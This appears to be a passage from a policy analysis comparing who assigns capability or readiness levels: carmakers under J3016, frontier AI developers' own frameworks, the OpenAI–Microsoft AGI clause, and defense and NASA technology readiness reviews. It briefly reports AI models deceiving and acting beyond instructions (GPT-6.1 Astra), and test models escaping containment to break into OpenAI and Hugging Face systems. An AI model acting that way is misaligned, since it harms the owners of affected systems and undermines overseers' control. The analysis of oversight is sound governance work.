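The companies declared higher or lower levels depending on the rules attached to them. Uber and Tesla described their systems as supervised in California, where autonomous systems required permits and public reports, while Tesla declared Level 4 in Texas, where doing so let it carry paying passengers. In its California marketing, which no such rule constrained, Tesla claimed much more autonomy than in its letters to the DMV. Three declarations from two companies can't show how often this happens, and nobody investigates a declaration that looks right. Still, they suggest that regulators should expect a company to favor the level most advantageous to it, which may be the lower one.

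Any corrections came only after the cars were on the road. California stopped Uber within a week, largely because the DMV could cancel the cars' registrations without waiting for a court. The advertising case took more than three years from the first charges, and customers kept using the software throughout. In both cases officials relied on powers unrelated to J3016. Self-declared levels in other fields would need a similar power behind them before the harm from a wrong declaration became hard to undo.

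## Frontier AI developers that rate their own systems

Frontier AI developers mostly write their own scales of capability thresholds, test their own models against them and decide what to do about the results. Each company words its thresholds differently. A carmaker that declares a Level 4 feature also rates its own system, but it uses a scale that other people wrote.

### Who decides inside each company

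OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do damage before any customer uses it.

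OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and recommends steps such as approving a release or running more tests. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of the company's board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document for complying with laws such as the EU's AI Act, states that the company still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

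Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, contains the company's thresholds. The company's own specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. They draw on tests of the models' capabilities and behavior, including some by outside parties. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

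After making the decision, they notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Anthropic needs the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Google DeepMind also kept the decision inside the company. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance body judged whether the safety argument for a model that had reached a threshold was good enough for release.

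| Job | Driving feature under J3016 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the scale | SAE International and ISO | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Gathering the evidence | Manufacturer | OpenAI, with some outside testers | Anthropic, with some outside testers |
| Assigning the level | Manufacturer | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Checking the assigner | Nobody | A board committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, with outside reviewers in some cases |
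| Acting on the result | Drivers, buyers and regulators | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

### When outsiders get a look

Both companies publish system cards, which describe a new model and its test results. Anthropic also publishes its Risk Reports with some parts removed. It may cut material to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. At least 200 employees see the full text and could report a misleading public version.

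Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review even if neither condition is met, and it has to approve the reviewers.

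A review looks fairly demanding once it starts. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost everything in the report, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

The threshold that triggers a compulsory review has been hard to write. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic said the threshold would not be met if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace was flat or slowing. The company explained that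 it wants to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration, and that in the excluded case the existing trend might simply continue.

That definition may well be right, but Anthropic both writes and applies it, so when it settled this technical question, it also decided when it would have to call in outside reviewers.

A developer can also change the consequences of reaching a level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with narrower ones, such as delaying a very capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

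### How OpenAI declared a model Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

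OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, after more testing, the company concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra along with its *Safety overview* (2026). The company limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

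OpenAI accepted restrictions on its work because of a preliminary finding, before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. In the week after August 7, the computing power going to one kind of training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, although other models took up most of what this freed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models used an additional 20% or so of the computing power used by the work being monitored. This is decent evidence that a developer can declare an inconvenient level without an outsider forcing it to.

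### The automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, five days after the company declared Astra Critical, announced that the company had reached this goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

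Much of the evidence was about how heavily OpenAI's researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the research organization was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

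OpenAI also used an AI system to classify whether the agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers assigned. Excluding uncertain outcomes, it found that success rates had generally risen between January and July. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes had needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the goal, since the definition allows for human direction. A stricter definition that required an intern to finish a day's work alone might have produced a different answer.

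Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. However, OpenAI called its measurements preliminary, explained some of their weaknesses and said that it and other companies should be required to track this kind of progress publicly. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further at the same time and called for mandatory safety rules.

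The intern was a company goal, not a capability threshold, so wrongly declaring it achieved would do limited harm. If safeguards depended on a similar definition, the choice between "under human direction" and "alone" could decide whether they applied.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves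 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This judgment was about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not whether it is capable of something dangerous. A company can learn about misaligned behavior early because it watches its own staff and test systems work with the model for weeks before outsiders have access. OpenAI also gave up a product it could have sold, at a time when it was releasing new models every few weeks.

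But people outside the company learned of the decision only because a newspaper found out and OpenAI then confirmed it. They could not tell how far the model had fallen short, or by how much earlier models had passed. If the bar had been somewhat lower, GPT-6.1 Astra might have gone on sale in October with a safety overview, and the public would have had little reason to suspect anything.

### Arguing with a developer's finding

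A particular finding is hard to dispute without seeing the evidence, so critics have found it easier to challenge definitions and arrangements. When OpenAI revised its thresholds in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague. That threshold depended on a model "automating" attacks, although a model might make human attackers far more dangerous before it could automate anything. The commentary also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, and by September 2026 OpenAI had declared that Astra met that threshold.

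The developers have a reasonable defense of loose wording. Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance in 2024, because such tests could miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and because the most accurate tests kept changing. The drawback is that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes a matter of judgment. When Anthropic determined in early 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work.

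OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, some of the company's models got past the controls meant to contain them and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to break into Hugging Face's systems. The incident raised a question about OpenAI's ratings because none of the models involved had been rated Critical, the company's top level. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model as Critical.

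The break-in doesn't show that OpenAI had rated the models too low. The Critical threshold requires successful attacks on many well-defended systems or a novel attack from start to finish, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. An outside assessor would still want to compare the details of the break-in with the wording of the threshold, but if anyone made that comparison, it was OpenAI.

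Outsiders and OpenAI have also disagreed about who does the assessing. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganization wouldn't make any particular finding wrong, but the public has no register of a developer's assessors and couldn't easily establish whether this team still existed.

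### The AGI clause

OpenAI did once agree to let outsiders confirm a level. The level was AGI, and a great deal of Microsoft's money depended on it.

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. For years afterward, their agreement included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a contract needs a more concrete definition than the charter's.

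In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to apply than the definition in OpenAI's charter, although "able to generate" leaves room for argument. It is also a strange measure of intelligence, because passing might depend more on whether OpenAI charges for a system, and how many customers pay, than on how capable the system is.

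Under a process OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. A declaration would matter less to Microsoft than under the old clause, since it would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 even after AGI, as Fortune reported.

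The companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. In a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear that they had no shared definition. As announced, the panel would begin work only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. The panel could have rejected a premature claim, but the announcement gave it no way to act if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it.

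In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Their agreement of April 27 removed the need for either. It gives Microsoft a non-exclusive license through 2032 and continues OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The panel had apparently never received a declaration of AGI to verify.

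Microsoft had good reason to want a check on OpenAI's declaration, because it could have lost valuable rights if the declaration was false. No counterparty has a similar incentive to check a developer's findings on capability thresholds. If a developer wrongly finds that a model is below a threshold, the people at risk are mostly members of the public, who have no contract with the company and take no part in negotiations.

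### The case for letting developers decide

Carmakers have a case for rating their own systems because they know more about them and can rate them faster, and the same case applies to AI developers. A developer can test a model with its safeguards switched off, read the records of its internal use and compare it with unreleased versions. Some thresholds also depend on facts about the company. To find out whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, for example, an assessor would need to know what work those researchers do.

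OpenAI restricted Astra within a day of concluding that it might be Critical, whereas Anthropic's outside reviewers get 30 days to comment on a report. Secrecy is also a concern, because evidence that a model can break into well-defended systems may include instructions for doing so. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, accept that giving auditors more technical access improves their work but increases the risk of leaks.

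The last argument for self-rating is that only the developer can stop a training run or withdraw a model, and the people with that power will find it harder to blame someone else for a bad decision if they assigned the level themselves. At Anthropic, two named officers have to approve each report.

The main reply is that this justifies having developers gather evidence and raise the first alarm, but not letting them assign the final level. A developer can share what it knows with a trusted assessor under strict confidentiality, as Anthropic plans to do in some cases. It can also restrict a model immediately and let someone else confirm the level later.

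The reassuring cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI's decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra became news because the company restricted or withdrew something. If a company mistakenly found that a model was below a threshold, the result would be an ordinary product launch. Findings that a model is below a threshold probably need outside checking most, but in late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance mostly covered narrow technical questions, with little evidence that it extended to whether companies followed their own safety frameworks.

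One proposal is an internal audit team that reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. This would keep secrets inside the company and could catch a finding that executives had pushed through. But the auditors would still work for the developer, and the public would have to trust the board's account of the result.

The developers don't defend self-declaration as a permanent arrangement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before certain frontier training runs continue, which would give an assessor something definite to examine. OpenAI has also asked governments to strengthen public institutions that can test models before release. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each one is good enough.

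## The program assesses and outsiders review: technology readiness in US defense and NASA

US defense programs divide the work roughly as Anthropic suggests for frontier AI, with one party making a case and another deciding whether it is good enough. The program manager, the official in charge of buying a system such as a new aircraft or radar, organizes the technology readiness assessment (TRA) that produces the technology readiness levels (TRLs), and people outside the program review it.

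A contractor usually builds the technology and the program buys it, so the program manager is more like a customer checking a supplier's claims than a carmaker under J3016. But the manager also has a schedule to keep.

### A defense assessment from start to finish

The Department of Defense's 2023 guidebook follows five steps that GAO recommended in 2020. The guidebook is only advice, but some of the laws and policies behind it are binding.

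**Planning and choosing the team.** The program manager writes a plan that sets out the assessment's purpose, the definitions the team will use and how it will handle dissent. The manager decides what expertise the team needs, after consulting the Pentagon's research and engineering office and getting approval from more senior acquisition officials. The manager then assigns the members and tells those officials who they are.

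A typical team has three to five experts. They need current experience in the field and in judging maturity, and they must be independent of the program. Many come from government laboratories or research centers. If a program can't find enough independent people, the department suggests creating a separate review board to check the team's work and settle its disagreements with the manager.

The manager also briefs the team, and the briefing should include examples and instructions for deciding whether a technology has worked in a "relevant environment". The funding decision depends on that judgment, so a manager could influence it through the briefing without hiding any test results.

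**Listing the critical technologies.** The program manager draws up the first list of technologies to assess, using two sets of questions. The first set covers technical matters, such as whether the technology is new, modified or going into an unfamiliar environment. The second covers whether a poor understanding of the technology could significantly affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology belongs on the list if at least one answer in each set is yes. The expert team and the research office can recommend additions or deletions, and the acquisition executive of the military service reviews and approves the list.

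This step matters because a technology that isn't on the list doesn't get a level. The department warns that managers who have seen a technology work before may think it needs no assessment, even when the new program will use it differently. It also describes artificial intelligence and machine learning as a rich source of critical technologies. One of its examples is a neural network that identifies unexploded ordnance.

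The experts compare test data, designs and analysis with the written definition of each technology readiness level. The definitions don't cover every case, so the experts often have to judge whether a technology has done something equivalent to what the definition describes.

Much of that judgment concerns the test environment. For TRL 5 or 6, the conditions have to be stressful and represent the full range of intended uses, so a few demonstrations in favorable conditions are not enough. The developer can test across that range, or test the most important uses and extend the results to the rest with accepted methods of analysis.

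The right test also depends on what the technology is for. In one of the department's examples, a display that projects images into a soldier's eye reached TRL 6 through tests with vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots. To reach TRL 7, it would have to work for infantry soldiers, who carry it on foot through combat and bad weather. For a missile's sensor, motion almost always matters, so engineers normally have to fly the sensor attached to an aircraft or another missile to reach TRL 5. If motion didn't matter, a test from a tower might support that level. To reach TRL 6, they then have to demonstrate the sensor on a prototype or substitute missile.

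If the evidence is insufficient, the experts ask the manager for more. They can also decline to assign a TRL when the tests were too unrealistic or the results were inconclusive, although the department says this is unusual.

The guidebook is slightly inconsistent about who writes the report. Its list of responsibilities assigns it to the program manager, but in the steps it takes from GAO, the leader of the expert team starts the draft. In both versions, the report includes the experts' findings, and the manager or another official can attach a written disagreement. If someone finds a factual error, the team leader corrects it with the team's agreement and logs how the team resolved each issue.

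The service's acquisition executive approves the report and sends it to the research and engineering office. That office, which doesn't have to accept the experts' conclusion, writes its own memo on whether the technologies have worked in a relevant environment, whether a waiver would be acceptable and whether the plans to reduce risk are adequate.

**Using the findings.** The memo goes to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether the program moves to its next phase. This official makes the final determination and can approve the program, make it wait, grant a waiver or consider relaxing its requirements. For each immature technology, the program manager can either prepare a plan to bring it to the required level or switch to an alternative. The department considers it unacceptable to find a technology immature and assume it will mature without intervention.

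### How the program manager got the job

Program managers used to have less control over the assessment. Under the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009), an independent review team conducted it. The senior science and technology official of the military service directed the work and nominated the team's members, who were supposed to come from a mix of the service, other government agencies and outside bodies such as universities. The program manager had to pay for the assessment and supplied the evidence, and could suggest what expertise the team needed, but didn't choose the members.

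The department changed this in 2011. Tzau (2011), an Army engineer, described the new arrangement at a conference that October. The program manager conducted the assessment "with the assistance of an independent team", and the Pentagon's research office based its own advice to the milestone decision authority partly on the result.

The department probably wanted to give the assessment to the person who could act on it. In 2009 it treated the formal TRA as a check on the program, separate from the manager's own work to reduce risk. By October 2011, Tzau was describing a TRA as covering risk as well as maturity. The program manager has to deal with the risk, for example by paying for another test or keeping an older technology in reserve. The 2023 guidebook goes further and describes the TRA's main purpose as giving the manager a full picture of the technical risks.

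The department may also have wanted less paperwork. In 2009 it required a formal TRA of every acquisition program at two milestones, while Tzau's definition mentions only major programs.

Under the 2023 guidebook, a service's acquisition executive can still use the older arrangement and put the science and technology official in charge of a particular assessment.

### The independent technical risk assessment

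For major programs, the department has a second process that leaves less of the work to the program manager. According to the department's 2023 account of the law, the milestone decision authority must base the certification of a program's technology on an independent technical risk assessment (ITRA).

The Department of Defense (2020) set out how to conduct a technology readiness assessment. The research and engineering office runs the assessment for major programs whose milestones are decided at the Pentagon's top level. The military services and defense agencies run it for the others, and the head of the research and engineering office determines who approves the results.

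Independence has a stricter meaning here than in a TRA. Team members can't have obligations to the program, have conflicts of interest, or be in the direct chain of command between the program and the milestone decision authority. The last condition excludes the manager's superiors, who may want the program approved as much as the manager does. Others in the same service remain eligible, so an Army team can assess an Army program.

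Technology maturity is only one of the eight areas of technical risk the team covers, which also include software, cybersecurity and manufacturing. Team members read documents and models, attend the program's own reviews, and visit the program office and the main contractor. The department provides detailed criteria for the assessment but tells teams not to send them to the program or contractor as a questionnaire. That seems wise, because the program or contractor would then be filling in much of its own assessment.

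The program manager sees a preliminary report and can point out factual mistakes or start fixing problems before the team finishes. The final report should reach the approving official early enough for approval at least 30 days before the milestone.

A program that has an ITRA doesn't have to produce a TRA report, but it still has to assess and document the maturity of its critical technologies. The ITRA team can use that material as evidence for its own assessment. This is now the arrangement for most of the programs where a wrong TRL would be most expensive.

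| Job | TRA in 2009 | TRA in 2023 | ITRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experts | Service's science and technology official | Program manager | Team leader, normally a government official outside the program |
| Supplying the evidence | Program manager | Program manager | Program and contractor, with visits by the team |
| Assessing the technology | Independent review team | Independent expert team | ITRA team |
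| Reviewing or approving the result | Pentagon research directorate, for the largest programs | Pentagon research and engineering office | Pentagon research and engineering office, or the service |
| Deciding whether the program proceeds | Milestone decision authority | Milestone decision authority | Milestone decision authority |

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon issued a new edition of its TRA guidance in February 2025, according to AFACPO, which tracks changes in acquisition policy. The new edition still covers roles, critical technologies and support for milestone decisions. MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the government, still linked to it in June 2026 in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a guide to getting new technology into military use. MITRE treats the TRL as one of five kinds of readiness, which also include whether the military can manufacture the technology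 at a reasonable cost and whether anyone has committed to buying it.

Larger reforms followed that November. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists directives that turned the acquisition system into a "Warfighting Acquisition System", meant to deliver weapons sooner. GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* reported that President Trump signed a defense act in December that shifted authority toward executives in charge of whole portfolios of programs. According to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, the Air Force called its part of the overhaul a move from a "compliance-based process" toward speed.

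The department's written instructions on assessing technology seem to have changed much less. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records an April 2026 revision of the general operating instruction but lists no replacement for the 2020 engineering instruction that sets the rules for ITRAs. But an independent review slows a program at least a little, and officials now under orders to move faster may give it less time or overrule it more often.

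One of the reforms could affect TRLs indirectly. AFACPO reports that a council of senior officers no longer validates requirements from a single military service. Experts judge a technology against what the system has to do, so if a service can relax a requirement more easily, it can also make a TRL easier to reach.

### What GAO expects of a team

GAO consulted more than 180 experts between 2013 and 2019 to define a good assessment, and concluded that one should be credible, objective, reliable and useful. Credibility and objectivity depend most on who does the assessment.

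A credible team has expertise in the technologies on the list and understands what the system has to do, where it will operate and what other equipment it will have to work with. A radar specialist, for example, might miss the effect of salt water on a ship's antenna.

An objective team is independent and free from bias or influence from inside or outside the organization. It also verifies the test articles and results itself and bases each TRL on that evidence. A team of independent experts that accepts a contractor's summary of its own tests would meet only the first condition.

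GAO wants managers to check the report for factual accuracy and to put any disagreement with the TRLs in writing. This lets the rated party object without changing the result and leaves a record of who disagreed and why.

GAO's criteria have some force because its auditors may use them to judge a program's assessment. But the program manager can still choose a team that is formally independent while favoring experts with a reputation for being lenient.

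### An invented example: a sensor between TRL 5 and TRL 6

Suppose the Army wants to put an infrared sensor on an armored vehicle to spot incoming drones. The example and its test results are invented, but the rules are the Defense Department's as of 2023.

The contractor has connected the sensor's detector, cooling unit and processor on a laboratory bench and tested them with heated targets, on a vibration table and in a dust chamber. The sensor found the target in 47 of 50 trials. The contractor claims TRL 6, and the program manager repeats the claim in their own documents.

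The department accepts that a prototype can reach TRL 6 in a sufficiently realistic laboratory, but it expects the prototype to be close to the planned performance, weight and volume. When the ITRA team visits the contractor, it finds that the bench version weighs four times as much as the planned sensor and that its cooling unit plugs into the wall. The team concludes that the sensor is at TRL 5, because the contractor has shown that the components work together in realistic simulated conditions.

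The program manager reads this in the preliminary report and offers more evidence. A lighter prototype, close to the final design, once rode on a truck for an afternoon and detected all six drones that flew past. The team agrees that this prototype is good enough for TRL 6. But the afternoon was clear and the road was smooth, and the Army needs the sensor to work in dust and rain on a vehicle crossing rough ground. The dust and vibration tests used the heavy bench version, and there is no accepted method for applying those results to the lighter one. The team keeps the sensor at TRL 5, though a different team might have rated it higher.

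The law refers to technology demonstrated in a relevant environment, and the department's 2009 deskbook stated that this meant TRL 6. The manager could also argue that TRL 5 is enough because its definition mentions a relevant environment too. However, TRL 5 involves validating components, whereas TRL 6 involves demonstrating a prototype or model of the system.

At Milestone B, the milestone decision authority could make the program wait eight months while the contractor tests the light prototype in bad weather and on rough ground. The program could instead receive a waiver, with a plan and a budget for finishing the tests during full engineering development. In 2009 the department said it would grant such waivers only in extraordinary circumstances, and the law required it to explain each one to Congress in writing within 30 days. The Army could also use an older radar that it already trusts,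 or require the sensor to work only in clear weather. If it relaxed the requirement, the same truck test might come close to supporting TRL 6 without any improvement to the sensor.

Without the outside team, the program would probably have started full development with a sensor at a nominal TRL 6. If the light version's cooling unit had then failed on rough ground, the Army would have had to redesign it while paying for the rest of the vehicle program.

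### NASA's version

NASA leaves more of the arrangement to its centers. Staff from the chief engineer's and chief technologist's offices led the team that wrote NASA's guide to TRAs, and each center contributed one or two representatives. The guide recommends a common approach, but its appendix gives examples of separate processes at Goddard Space Flight Center, Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*, Beauchamp and Frerking (2023) present a five-step process and an example of how their own laboratory, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses the guide. They list communication between disciplines as one reason to do an assessment.

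NASA's guide also suggests assessing how risky it would be to bring a technology to a higher level, which a TRL doesn't capture. Two instruments can both be at TRL 5 even if one needs a routine test to reach TRL 6 and the other needs a material that nobody has made.

A standing review board also reviews larger NASA space projects at several points in their life. It assesses the whole project, including design, budget, schedule and risks, so technology maturity is only part of its work. One of its reviews is the preliminary design review, by which time NASA generally wants new technologies to have reached TRL 6.

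The senior officials who convene the board usually include the head of the NASA directorate that pays for the mission and the director of the center that manages it. For the largest projects, they also include officials at headquarters. The convening officials appoint the chair and agree to the other members, who can come from inside or outside NASA but must be independent of the project. The board reports to these officials and to the management councils that advise on whether the project should continue. It can recommend changes to the project but can't order them.

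The project manager therefore doesn't choose the board, so NASA's arrangement looks more like the Pentagon's in 2009 than the Pentagon's current TRA. The separation is incomplete, though, because a center director may be keen to keep a large project, and the directorate may have spent years defending it to Congress.

### The buyer's interest and the manager's

The best argument for giving the program a large role is that the buyer suffers the consequences of a wrong level. If the Army accepts a technology as TRL 6 when it should have been rated TRL 5, the Army faces the delays and redesign. GAO concluded in 1999 that maturing new technology before including it in a product was perhaps the most important factor in the product's success. A sensible buyer should want to know that a sensor is immature before committing to the vehicle built around it.

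The program is also well placed to judge how ready the technology is. Its manager can get test data from the contractor, knows what the system is supposed to do and, unlike a visiting expert, can act on a bad result. Since a TRL depends on tests that have already taken place, outsiders can check the program's work against the records more easily than they could check a carmaker's design intent.

The objection is that the buyer and the program manager are different parties. The department, and ultimately the taxpayer, pays for a wrong TRL. The manager has to get the program through its milestone, where a low TRL can mean a delay or lost funding, and may have moved to another post by the time an immature technology causes trouble. The contractor has a similar interest in a high TRL, so the two parties that know the technology best may both prefer one.

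Independent experts reduce this problem, but under the 2023 guidebook the manager chooses and briefs them and also draws up the first list of technologies. The research office's review is a better safeguard because the office doesn't run the program. The ITRA is better still because its team can visit the contractor and look at the hardware, though the team mostly sees tests that the program or contractor chose to run.

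These checks also come fairly late. Thompson, a planner at the Air Force Research Laboratory, studied the period before a formal program exists with Frankford and other colleagues. Their *Technology Maturity Assessment Process Recommendations Version 1.0* (2022) found that people at every stage of the laboratory's work asked for TRLs, but only formal acquisition programs assigned them systematically. The laboratory had no systematic method of its own and no documented verification of the TRLs it assigned. A program manager might therefore plan a budget and schedule around a laboratory's TRL years before any independent expert examines it, and by then a lower TRL would be much harder to accept.

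## Government bodies as assessors or reviewers of frontier AI

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the defense program office, which buys a technology and organizes its assessment. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI decide to train a model, pay for the training, run most of the tests and then sell access to customers who did not commission it. No public official has signed a contract for the model or has to explain its delays to Congress.

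The best argument for giving a defense program office a large role in assigning the level is that the buyer bears the consequences if the level is wrong. With frontier AI, the public would bear most of the harm from a developer's mistake, which weakens the case for copying the defense arrangement. A developer can still organize the assessment, but it would have the same conflict of interest as a contractor grading its own sensor, except that the developer will usually want a low level where the contractor wants a high one.

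Someone also has to act on the assessment. In defense, the milestone decision authority can stop a program from moving to its next phase. No US official has comparable power over the training of an AI model, so even a correct government review could have no effect.

Military purchasing is a partial exception. In July 2025, the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A department that buys a model can ask for test results, try the model in its own systems and refuse to pay. If a program built the model into a larger system, the model could count as a critical technology and get a TRL. But that TRL would only cover how far the model had been proven in its intended military use. A model could be at TRL 9 for sorting maintenance records and still be dangerous if a hacker used it. The company would also have trained the model mainly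 for commercial customers, and could keep selling it to them if the Pentagon turned it down.

### The US center

The obvious American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test major models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, and the center can't require a company to submit a model or stop a release.

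The center has done useful tests. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. But anyone could download DeepSeek's models, so the center didn't need the company's cooperation. A critical report on an unreleased American model would be a harder test of its independence, because the developer could respond by withholding its next model from the center.

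The center has published much less lately. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it stopped releasing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. The center gets $10 million a year. If each employee costs $250,000, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

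Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people argue that the arrangement might bring the center more attention and money, but officials could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed the AI industry. The Pentagon's research office also reviews programs that its own department wants to succeed, but it writes its memo under published procedures. An informal reporting line leaves much less of a record if someone asks for a change.

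Congress could make the center harder to close quietly by establishing it in law. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would do this and authorize the center's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The center and its parent, NIST, have been helping to write tests. Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the center, to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). NIST also launched a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, July 2026), which should make it harder for developers to train on the questions. Neither project settles who would decide that a model had reached a capability threshold.

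### A classified rating

For cyberattacks, the US government has given that decision to someone else. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that meets the standard becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

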